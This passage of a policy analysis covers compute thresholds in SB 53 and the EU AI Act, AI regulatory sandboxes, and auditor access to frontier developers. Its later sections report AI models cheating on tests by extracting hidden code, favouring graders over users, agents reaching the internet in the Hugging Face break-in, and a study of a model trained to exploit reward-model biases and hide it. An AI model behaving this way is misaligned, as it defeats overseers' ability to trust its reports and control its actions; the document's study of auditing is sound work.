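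SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analyses the June 2024 version of the bill, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety protocol naming the tests that would show the model was safe enough and the conditions for a shutdown. A new state body would have received a copy of the protocol. The committee said this was not a licensing scheme, and the state body would not have had to approve the protocol before training could start.

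SB 53 is the successor to SB 1047 that California's politicians could agree on. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* finds that it lacks SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risks, its compulsory audits and its dedicated regulatory board. SB 53 also does not require a shutdown capability. For the regulation of training, the main loss is SB 1047's requirement that a developer have a plan for each covered model before training it. SB 53 requires only a general plan, and only from large companies.

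### What goes into the total

The estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁵ covers only one pass through the training data on the path that led to the finished model. Real projects use more computation, and the rules differ on how much of it counts. Suppose that the example model's developer:

- abandons some branches of the run, which adds a tenth to the pre-training computation;
- generates 20 trillion synthetic tokens with a model of the same size and keeps 5 trillion for training;
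- generates 2 trillion tokens of practice attempts for reinforcement learning and trains on all of them.

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six.

| Activity | Computation (× 10²⁴ FLOP) | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, successful path | 24 | Count | Counts |
| Abandoned branches | 2.4 | Unclear | Not mentioned |
| Private synthetic data, including rejects | 8 | Count | Not mentioned |
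| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 | Count | Counts |
| Total | 37.6 | 35.2 or 37.6 | At least 27.2 |

The example model is above the EU's threshold and below California's whichever way its operations are counted. If each activity took three times as many operations, the activities that SB 53 mentions would total 8.2 × 10²⁵, below California's threshold, but all four activities together would total 1.13 × 10²⁶, above it. The developer's duties would then depend on which activities count as "training".

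**Discarded runs.** The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving abandoned branches out of a model's training compute. Casper and colleagues object that this would let developers hide much of their work, and would count every branch that helped to produce the model. The EU guidelines exclude research that only informs staff, such as failed experiments, but do not mention runs that engineers roll back and resume. Abandoned branches of the main run should count, because they are logged and the developer needed them to find an approach that worked. Small experiments are much harder to assign to one model when their results help several.

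**Synthetic data.** Under the EU's approach, developers count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including samples they discard. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the computation for all 100. It can leave out publicly accessible synthetic data, because nobody can reliably separate it from other public text. Casper and colleagues would also exempt free resources, but suggest counting anything the same developer released shortly before the project, for example within six months. Otherwise, a developer could publish part of its own work and then treat it as free.

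SB 53 expressly counts the computation used for reinforcement learning. The EU's general rule is to count all computation that adds to the model's abilities, which would include the model's practice attempts as well as the updates. But developers need not count the computation used to train a separate model that scores the attempts. An estimate based only on pre-training tokens becomes less reliable as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training computation.

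In distillation, a developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one. The EU guidelines leave the computation that went into the large model out of the smaller model's total. Casper and colleagues would include it, and give the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as an example. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, but that figure excluded the cost of the more powerful model from which V3 had learned. A general weakness of the EU's approach is that a capable model can have a small total. The Commission can still designate such a model, but only if it notices it.

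**Safety work.** Both the Commission and Casper and colleagues leave safety tests out of the computation count, so that developers don't test less to lower their total. They disagree about training a model to refuse criminal requests. Casper and colleagues would exempt this training if the developer can show that it doesn't also improve the model's abilities, while the Commission counts all computation that changes the parameters. The Commission's rule is easier to check, and it is unlikely to discourage much safety work because this training is usually a small part of the total.

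Casper and colleagues also propose that developers itemise what they counted, what they left out and why. This would help more than a perfect definition, because an auditor could compare each item with the logs. The Commission currently requires developers to submit a description of their method with the notice, and expects them to document their assumptions.

### Changes by another company

If the original developer keeps training a model, the extra computation counts toward the same total. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible as a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative threshold for a significant change is more than a third of the original training computation.

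A third of the example model's training compute is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that trains all the model's parameters would reach this after about 6.7 trillion tokens. Even if each of the K2 Team's 16.6 million fine-tuning examples contained 10,000 tokens, they would total 166 billion tokens, or 2.5 per cent of that amount. If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold instead, which it would reach after 2.8 trillion tokens.

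The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify. The rule protects the many businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes, and it makes sense for documentation duties. It is much weaker as a measure of danger. If $200 of further training can remove a model's safety precautions, the amount of computation is a poor indicator of how risky the change is.

American thresholds would not cover such changes either. SB 1047 set its fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the example model's entire pre-training used. SB 53 counts the computation used for later modifications toward a model's total, but a company is a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, enough computation itself to meet the threshold. A business that lightly adapts someone else's frontier model would therefore not qualify.

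### Models that never leave the company

SB 53 is relatively clear that it covers unreleased models. It defines a frontier model by its training, not its release, and counts risks from development, storage and internal use as possible catastrophic risks. Large developers must explain how they manage the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and a model that stays inside the company does not need a public report.

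The duty to report incidents is narrower. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls can also count, if the deception substantially increases such a risk. On the facts OpenAI has reported, the break-in at Hugging Face would not clearly have met any of these conditions, even if the research model was large enough for SB 53 to cover.

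The EU's position is less certain. The AI Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development before that point. But the Commission also counts internal use as placing a model on the market when the model is essential to a product or service for others, or when its use affects the rights of people in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, adds that the exemption for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk.

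Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, uses OpenAI's research model as an example and concludes that companies can't assume the EU AI Act doesn't cover an unreleased model. A developer that uses the model to write code for a public chatbot should probably expect the Act to apply. If staff only test the model on isolated computers, the developer can more plausibly call it research. Using the model to generate training data for its successor falls somewhere in between, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative answer.

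This uncertainty weakens the advance notice. A developer may know before training that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP but not have decided whether to release it, and could argue that it has nothing to report yet. Legislators could avoid the problem by tying the notice to the start of training, as the 2023 executive order did.

### Computation, money or ability

By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change SB 53's definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions that will determine how the law works. Under the act, the department must consider whether developers can know in advance that the law applies to them, how complex the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These three criteria are useful for comparing the possible triggers for coverage.

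Developers plan a training run's computation in advance and can make a basic estimate with one multiplication. Outsiders have more difficulty verifying it, because the records belong to the developer and detecting an undeclared run is a separate technical problem. A fixed computation threshold also becomes less informative over time. Crowell & Moring cite projections that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will grow from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, exceeding that threshold will no longer show that a model is among the most advanced. Better methods meanwhile allow developers to build capable models below it.

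Auditors know how to check spending from invoices, but changing prices can alter which runs a spending threshold covers. On the assumptions used above, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 56 million chip-hours, which cost $112 million at $2 an hour and $84 million at $1.50. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act required a model to pass both a computation test and a $100 million test, so that fall in price would have removed the run from their scope. Casper and colleagues recommend that passing either test should be enough. They point out that a developer can shift between spending and computation by replacing data written by people, which is expensive but needs no computation, with synthetic data, which is cheaper but needs a lot.

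Capability is closest to what legislators care about, and the EU formally bases systemic risk on it. But before training, developers can only forecast a model's abilities, and others can't easily check those forecasts. Capability works better as a way to correct the computation test. The Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below the computation threshold, and a developer can argue that an ordinary model above it should not be classed as a systemic risk.

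Company size is easy to verify, but revenue is a poor measure of what a laboratory can build. A new company with billions from investors and no revenue could train a model far above 10²⁶ operations and still avoid SB 53's duty to publish a risk plan. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending test would include that company.

The best arrangement is to require a short notice before any training run above a set amount of computation, since a notice costs almost nothing and a few unnecessary notices do little harm. Regulators should also be able to add models based on their abilities. Legislators can then reserve expensive duties, such as audits, for developers with large research budgets, whether or not they have customers.

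## Running a regulatory sandbox for AI development

In a regulatory sandbox, a developer builds or tests a system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. This can give the regulator a much closer view of a training run than an advance notice does. A regulatory sandbox is different from a technical sandbox, which is an isolated computer environment where engineers run software safely.

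### From British finance to AI

Regulatory sandboxes began in finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced one for young financial technology firms in 2015 and opened applications in 2016. Selected firms could launch a product on a small scale, with fewer rules and less risk of punishment. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a review of the first ten years, Allen reports that more than 50 countries have set up their own versions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted about 100 sandboxes in 2023, including some for self-driving vehicles and legal services.

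A regulator running a sandbox can supervise a test and advise the company on how the law applies, without waiving any rules. It can also waive some rules during the test. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) did both. Only supervision lets a regulator see how a company builds its product, and supervision doesn't require a waiver. Many financial regulators already advise firms through separate offices called innovation hubs.

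Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act offer supervision, advice and protection from fines. Other sandboxes in Europe can go further. On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed on common principles for sandboxes in general, which allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles come from a non-binding proposal that the Commission made in September. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a discreet way of simplifying regulation from below.

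### The EU deadline and the Spanish pilot

Every EU country must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, either its own or one it shares with others. The original deadline was a year earlier. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed it, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. Most countries had made little progress. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), published in April, still relied on a count from August 2025, when only Spain had a working sandbox. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had announced nothing. (These figures leave one of the 27 countries unaccounted for.)

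The new timetable is tight for companies. The AI Act's main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and education, start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are not part of a regulated product. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes the full three months to answer an application, the applicant would have about a month in the sandbox before the duties apply. Makers of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028.

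The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for systems that it alone supervises. These are mainly systems developed by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are built on. According to a Council of the EU document, the original proposal would have had the AI Office set up this sandbox from 2028, but the final text makes it optional.

Spain started its pilot before any of these deadlines. It limited the call for applications to 12 high-risk systems, according to a note by the law firm ECIJA (2024). Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026) reported that the participants first met in April 2025 and that 11 systems had completed the programme when it closed on 12 June 2026. The pilot also produced 16 guides on subjects such as risk management and data governance, which ECIJA's *AESIA publishes 16 guidelines for implementing the European AI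 Regulation* (2025) summarises.

One system Spain selected was MoGIA-MetCare, from the company Made of Genes. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) says it combines a patient's medical history with laboratory and genetic markers to estimate the risk of metabolic diseases, such as diabetes and obesity. A company with such a system would go through several stages in a sandbox under the AI Act. Articles 57 to 59 of the Act provide the framework, and the European Commission has to add the details. The Commission had not adopted its draft of those details, the *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), by April 2026, and the Omnibus has since added topics that the final version must cover.

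### Application, selection and the plan

Any company or public body that develops an AI system can apply to join the sandbox, provided the system is not yet on the market or is about to change substantially. The applicant fills in a form about itself and the project. Small firms normally pay nothing, while larger ones may have to cover the authority's costs. The authority must answer within three months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*.

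Under the draft, the authority considers why the company needs the sandbox, how much others could learn from the project, its benefit to the public, its maturity and economic viability, and how new the technology is. It does not have to consider how dangerous the system could be. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) doubts that authorities can judge economic viability. MoGIA-MetCare would be a reasonable candidate because it raises questions under both AI law and medical device law. The authority would choose from a written description, without seeing any training data, code or logs.

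The authority and the company then agree on a sandbox plan. It must describe the system, timeline, objectives, activities and relevant legal requirements, and state whether the project uses personal data. If the risks justify it, the plan also includes safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents. Made of Genes might agree, for example, to spend six months testing whether its estimates of diabetes risk are equally accurate for men and women, and to report any result below an agreed level.

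The authority learns from such a plan what the company intends to do, but the draft does not require a list of datasets, a schedule of checkpoints or an explanation of how the company scores its model during training. The EDPS recommended that plans at least specify the categories of personal data. An authority can insist on more, because no plan takes effect without its agreement, but its staff have to know what to ask for.

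### Supervision during training and testing

The AI Act's sandboxes are meant for training as well as testing, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. The authority advises the company, helps it identify risks and checks whether its precautions work. Under the draft, the authority must keep secure records of the activities and can request more information from the company. If the company wants to try the system on real patients, the plan must cover that trial.

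Neither text provides for officials to work at the company or view its training logs in real time. Suppose Made of Genes trained 30 versions of its model and presented only the one that scored best on a test. The scores of the other 29 would help the authority judge whether the best one was simply lucky, but it might never hear of them. It could request all the scores only if it suspected that other versions existed.

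Spain's pilot was closer to consultancy than to inspection. Companies first received training and advice on the Act's requirements, then analysed and adapted their own systems. This is useful to a small medical company that wants to obey the law, but much less useful to a regulator trying to find something that a developer has missed or prefers not to disclose.

### Using personal data

To train a system like MoGIA-MetCare, a company may want health records that hospitals collected to treat patients. Inside a sandbox, a company can reuse lawfully collected personal data to develop certain systems that serve a substantial public interest, such as preventing disease or making transport safer. The European Commission's *Article 59* page lists ten conditions. The strictest is that the company needs the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, and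 cannot meet them with anonymised or synthetic data.

The company must also keep the data in an isolated environment and watch for serious risks to the people concerned. It can't use the work to make decisions about them. For instance, Made of Genes probably couldn't change a patient's treatment based on what its model predicted from an old record.

The data protection authority takes part in the supervision, but the company keeps control of the personal data. The company's duty to keep logs of how it processed the data ends when it leaves the sandbox. It must delete the data when its participation ends or the permitted storage period runs out. A detailed description of the training, and the reasons for it, stays in the technical documentation, but an inspector who arrived a year later might have no data to check it against.

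The EDPS stresses that a company whose system falls outside Article 59 still needs a legal basis in data protection law, even in a sandbox. Article 59 would not help the example model's developer with medical records it had no right to use, because the article covers only lawfully collected data and a general-purpose model is hard to present as a project for one public purpose.

### Suspension, exit and protection from fines

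An authority can suspend a test, or a company's participation, if it finds significant risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that can't be reduced effectively. The draft also allows suspension when a company breaches the plan. The authority must inform the AI Office of any suspension. How early it can act depends on the incident reports and test results it receives. Suspension doesn't delete the model, and nobody needs a permit to train one in the EU, so a company could leave the sandbox and continue development outside it, as long as it broke no other law.

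When a company finishes in the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons learned and, on request, gives the company written proof of what it completed. These documents should speed up certification, because the bodies that certify and inspect products must take them "positively into account". But they don't count as approval or create a legal presumption that the system complies. Under the draft, they must describe activities and legal issues but need not reconstruct the training. The company must consent before the Commission can read an exit report or the report can be published in full, though the draft lets the authority publish important findings that aren't confidential.

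A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith pays no administrative fines for breaches of the AI Act. The protection also covers other laws if the authorities responsible for them took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance. It does not cover compensation, so Made of Genes would still be liable if a faulty estimate harmed a patient during a test.

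### A privacy sandbox and American waivers

Britain and Norway run AI sandboxes that focus on privacy law, and training data can be the main subject of their projects. Norway's data protection authority worked with the country's welfare agency, NAV, which wanted to predict how long people on sick leave would be away from work. To train the model, NAV needed the records of people whose sick leave had already ended. NAV's legal basis for using the finished tool was clearer than its legal basis for training the tool on those records. Testing the tool's predictions would not have revealed this problem.

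American schemes rely more on waivers. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 lets companies test an AI system for up to 36 months without a licence or registration they would otherwise need. The state's attorney general can't take action against them for breaking a waived rule. In return, companies submit quarterly reports on the system's performance, its risks and feedback from users. A regulator would learn from these reports how the product behaves, but not necessarily how the company trained it.

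In the United States, the proposed SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for waivers of federal rules, for two years at a time and up to ten years in total. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill an unprecedented route to broad deregulation. The bill would do little for the supervision of training, because there are few federal rules on how to train a model. A developer would rarely need a waiver for its training, and the bill would give it no other reason to show that training to anyone.

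The case for waivers is strongest in closed or over-regulated industries, where companies have little incentive to innovate. Allen takes this argument from the legal scholars Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy and points out that AI has attracted enormous investment without waivers.

### Evidence from the first ten years

The FCA published the first assessment of its sandbox in 2017. It reported that firms brought products to market faster and found it easier to raise money, and that its staff had worked with them on consumer safeguards.

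In 2024, economists at the Bank for International Settlements published the best-known independent study of the FCA's sandbox. The FCA admitted firms in successive groups, so the economists could compare firms that had entered with firms that had not yet entered. After entering, firms raised about 15 per cent more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by about 50 per cent. They survived longer and obtained more patents. In a separate study, Jayoung James Goo and Joo-Yeun Heo also found that sandboxes helped financial technology firms attract venture capital.

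The reason for this is less clear. Allen notes that the sandbox may have reduced investors' uncertainty about regulation, but investors may also have treated selection by the FCA as an endorsement. In that case, some of the gain may have come at the expense of firms the FCA did not select.

Neither study measures whether customers benefited or whether regulators wrote better rules afterwards, and the Bank for International Settlements economists say their results don't settle whether sandboxes are good for society. Allen's evidence on the public benefits is less encouraging. A 2019 report from the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance and a Cambridge research centre concluded that regulators could answer most of the questions raised in sandboxes without a live test. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had seriously underestimated the resources they would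 need. An international network of financial regulators also tried a cross-border sandbox, which received 38 applications, accepted nine, got two firms to live testing and never ran a second round.

Allen concludes that governments should be wary of AI sandboxes, and considers it foolhardy to suspend legal protections for the industry's benefit. Part of the argument has dated badly because it rests on the errors and limited business uses of AI in 2024 and early 2025. The rest applies mainly to waivers, which the AI Act largely avoids. If advice provides most of the benefit, as the 2019 report suggests, the EU has chosen the better form of sandbox. But regulators may then be able to give the same advice more cheaply without a sandbox.

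### Volunteers, lenient countries and capture

Allen also argues that regulators get a distorted picture because sandboxes are voluntary. They learn nothing about firms that designed their products to comply from the start, or about firms that claim the law doesn't apply to them. A developer with a reckless training method would have even less reason to volunteer. Sandboxes therefore can't be used to police AI development, but they can still help regulators write workable rules. Eleven Spanish projects may be enough to discover that a requirement is unclear, though not to estimate how many companies ignore it. Firms that never took part can also use the resulting guides.

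Companies complain instead that sandboxes take a long time and do not exempt them from showing that their systems comply with the AI Act. Spain's pilot took 14 months from the first meeting to the closing event. Automatically presuming that systems that complete a sandbox comply would be worse, because authorities would in effect certify systems they had helped to design, using evidence the companies had chosen. A sensible compromise is to require certifiers to give weight to the exit documents but leave them free to reject the system.

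A company may also look for the most lenient country, as the European Parliamentary Research Service warns. The AI Act addresses this by setting common rules and giving participation the same legal effect everywhere. However, if an exit report from a lenient authority counts for as much as one from a strict authority, companies have a reason to choose the lenient one. An EU-level sandbox would offer a common alternative for systems that the AI Office supervises, but companies would not have to use it. For other systems, publishing every exit report would let authorities see how carefully their counterparts had worked. That would require removing companies' right to refuse publication.

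The most serious objection is regulatory capture, in which officials come to put the industry's interests before the public's. This can happen without bribery, because officials may adopt a company's view of the risks when it supplies most of their information, or may want a project they selected to succeed. Ponce Solé (2026), writing about Spanish sandboxes, also lists distorted competition and a lack of transparency as dangers, but still considers sandboxes potentially valuable and recommends better coordination, clearer governance and stronger safeguards.

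Allen cites research by Douglas Sarro that gives some support to the worry about capture. Canadian securities regulators kept using sandbox tools to oversee cryptocurrency trading platforms long after the firms had nominally left the sandbox. The regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one familiar from traditional finance, or after consumers had suffered serious and public harm. Many risks of training an AI model have no familiar equivalent, so an authority that behaved the same way would often act too late.

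The AI Act offers some protection by involving data protection authorities and other specialist regulators in supervision. Authorities could also separate the staff who advise companies from those who investigate them. This would be particularly useful in Spain, where a draft AI law would make the country's AI supervision agency, AESIA, responsible for the compulsory sandbox (Management Solutions, 2026).

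### Putting a frontier training run through a sandbox

The AI Act's sandboxes are for AI systems, and Article 57 does not mention general-purpose models. The developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced at the time) might enter a chatbot together with its underlying model. An AI Office sandbox could take such a project, although smaller firms would have priority. It is unclear whether the protection from fines would also cover the Act's separate duties for the model. Spain's original rules for its pilot sandbox covered general-purpose and foundation models, but the call for applications was for high-risk systems.

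The timing would be difficult because pre-training the example model takes 56 days on 10,000 chips, less time than an authority has to answer an application. The developer would need to apply months ahead and agree on a plan before it had settled its data. If it then changed the data mix partway through training, as the K2 Team did, the draft would require both sides to agree to a revised plan.

Pausing a training run to wait for the regulator's approval would be expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 idle chips cost $480,000 a day, so a week's pause would add about $3.4 million to a $27 million run, unless the developer had other work for the chips. A workable plan would therefore let engineers act freely within set limits and require approval only for a few listed changes, such as using a new grader in reinforcement learning or giving the model internet access.

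The run also continues day and night, so keeping one supervisor on duty takes four or five full-time employees. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so constant supervision of a single run would occupy about one in eight of them. A fee from the developer could pay for more staff, but recruiting people who can interpret a training log might take longer than the run.

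Developers also have strong commercial reasons to hide their data mixes and training methods. The AI Act protects confidential information, and the draft asks companies to identify it in the plan. A frontier developer would probably list almost everything as confidential, so the public and other developers would learn little. The developer could limit the risk of leaks by having officials read the records on its premises, much as assessors placed inside companies do.

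A leading developer would gain little by joining a sandbox. It can already consult the AI Office informally, and the protection from fines helps most if a company expects to break the rules. But supervision could matter a lot in an emergency. If OpenAI had volunteered its test for supervision before the Hugging Face break-in, the sandbox plan could have required it to tell a regulator within an hour that its models were reaching the internet, and the regulator could have suspended the test.

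The EU's current sandboxes are poorly suited to an entire frontier training run, but a developer could enter a small part of one, such as a few days of reinforcement learning. The AI Office and the developer could then find out which logs an inspector needs, how soon they are available, and whether an outsider can understand them. Legislators could later require the same records from every large developer, including those that would not have volunteered for a sandbox.

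## Giving auditors access and choosing who they are

An auditor who can only query a finished model learns much less about its training than one who can read the logs and talk to the engineers. But deeper access also exposes more of the developer's secrets. Whoever orders an audit has to give the auditor as much access as the audit's question requires, and no more, and has to find an auditor whom both the developer and the public have reason to trust.

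### What each kind of access can reveal

| Access | What an auditor can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model | How it behaves in the situations the auditor tries | Why it behaves that way |
| Checkpoints and parameters | When a behaviour appeared, and something of how the model produces it | Which data or scores caused it |
| Training data | Whether banned material or test questions were in the collection | How often the model trained on them |
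| Training code and logs | What the developer rewarded, changed, restarted or abandoned | Anything nobody logged |
| Staff | Why people made their decisions, and which records exist | Whatever they don't know or won't say |

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch. OpenAI gave METR online access to the final model and to a version without its usual guardrails. It also shared the model's raw reasoning and answered a questionnaire in writing (METR, 2026). METR detected more cheating on its software tasks than it had with any public model tested on the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR would have needed the practice tasks and their scores to learn whether training had rewarded such tricks.

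Checkpoints help an auditor find out when in training a behaviour emerged. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI in which models increasingly put the grader's preferences above users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. An auditor with only the final model could see this preference but not how it grew. The example model's 120 milestone checkpoints take up 48 terabytes, and a thief could run the model from a leaked copy of just one. It therefore makes more sense for the auditor to work where the checkpoints are stored than for the developer to send out copies.

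An auditor usually needs both the data and the logs to establish a cause. A data list may show that the developer collected questions from a safety test, but only the code and logs show whether the developer trained the model on them. Asking staff is often the quickest way to learn about both. If an auditor had been free to interview OpenAI's employees, they might have heard, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company's models were reaching the internet. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

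### A search for a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared auditors with different levels of access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to look for concerning behaviour and its cause. The teams didn't know the goal or how the researchers had trained the model.

The goal was to get high scores from reward models, which grade responses in reinforcement learning, even where the grading was faulty. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about the supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those biases, and it began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. Further training taught it not to admit what it was doing.

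Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, prompted the model to behave in revealing ways and examined its internal workings. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

This shows that outsiders with deep access can uncover a goal that a model conceals, but not how often they would succeed. Even if such teams succeeded only half the time, three in a row would succeed one time in eight. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, it would be the team with the least access one time in four. The fourth team lacked both the data and the parameters, so its failure doesn't establish which of them mattered.

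The search was probably also easier than a real one. The training data contained documents that openly described the biases, and a team could find them if it thought to search for "reward model". In an ordinary training run, a model might learn to produce whatever its grader scores highly without any document describing that behavior. An auditor would then have to infer the behavior from scores and transcripts.

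### The first assessments inside developers

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by researchers at the policy institute GovAI, describes the first two attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic examining some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The visit did not cover training, but it shows why being inside helps, because METR found a flaw that it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR published its findings with some redactions.

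The second assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had behaved. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had to ask how OpenAI had put together the datasets they were reading, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts. Because they had so much material, they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

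On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, whom it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announced scope, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in detail.

| Assessor | Staff and time | Subject | Limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|
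| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether training encourages it | Selected models, checkpoints and training data; advance approval for staff contacts |
| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers, who study models' internal workings | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | First of two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; samples of its checkpoints and transcripts |
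| Transluce | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Selected tests and a handful of models; OpenAI decides on further requests |

Apollo's and METR's projects matter most for an audit of training. Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer. It will see checkpoints, data and records of the changes OpenAI made during training. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed run and access, and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed.

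Even on a long visit, auditors can read only a small part of a large run. Suppose the example model's 2 trillion tokens of practice attempts consist of 200 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. Six people who each read 100 attempts a day for 80 working days would read 48,000. If one attempt in 100,000 involved serious misconduct, the run would contain about 2,000 such attempts, and the readers would have less than a 40 per cent chance of seeing even one. To audit a run this large, auditors need good search tools and a way to check the AI systems that read on their behalf.

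OpenAI also has some control over what the assessors publish. Apollo plans two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Goodfire will publish some findings as its work goes on, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's general principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

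Under its agreement, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team switched off a check on a grader for two days. If the logs don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can publish only that OpenAI declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it works badly when the problem is that the logs are incomplete.

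Transluce has editorial control of its report, except that non-public information can be redacted. Its agreement forbids it to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found that an internal model like the one behind much of the Hugging Face break-in was dangerous, it would tell the committee but not the public.

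### Employee-like access, as promised and as signed

These terms give less access than OpenAI had led people to expect. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar complaints from other researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without advance approval approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

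OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get official statements on what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. He finds that plausible, but thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge.

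A more detailed standard was available before OpenAI signed. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for evaluators who are independent of the developer, several organisations with different expertise, open publication, protection from retaliation, and the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. OpenAI meets the condition on several organisations by having four assessors. Transluce's terms partly meet the condition on open publication, since it can contact the oversight committee directly but cannot publish results about internal models, and they do not meet the condition on access.

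The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept its promise. Still, no law required the programme, and Apollo's team alone will spend about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI, compared with three for METR's visit to Anthropic. The approval rule for staff contacts is probably the most harmful restriction, because an employee who is worried about a training decision is unlikely to ask the company's permission to mention it. Access to Slack is a harder case because messages contain customers' data and secrets unrelated to safety, but OpenAI could let assessors search the channels used by the teams under review.

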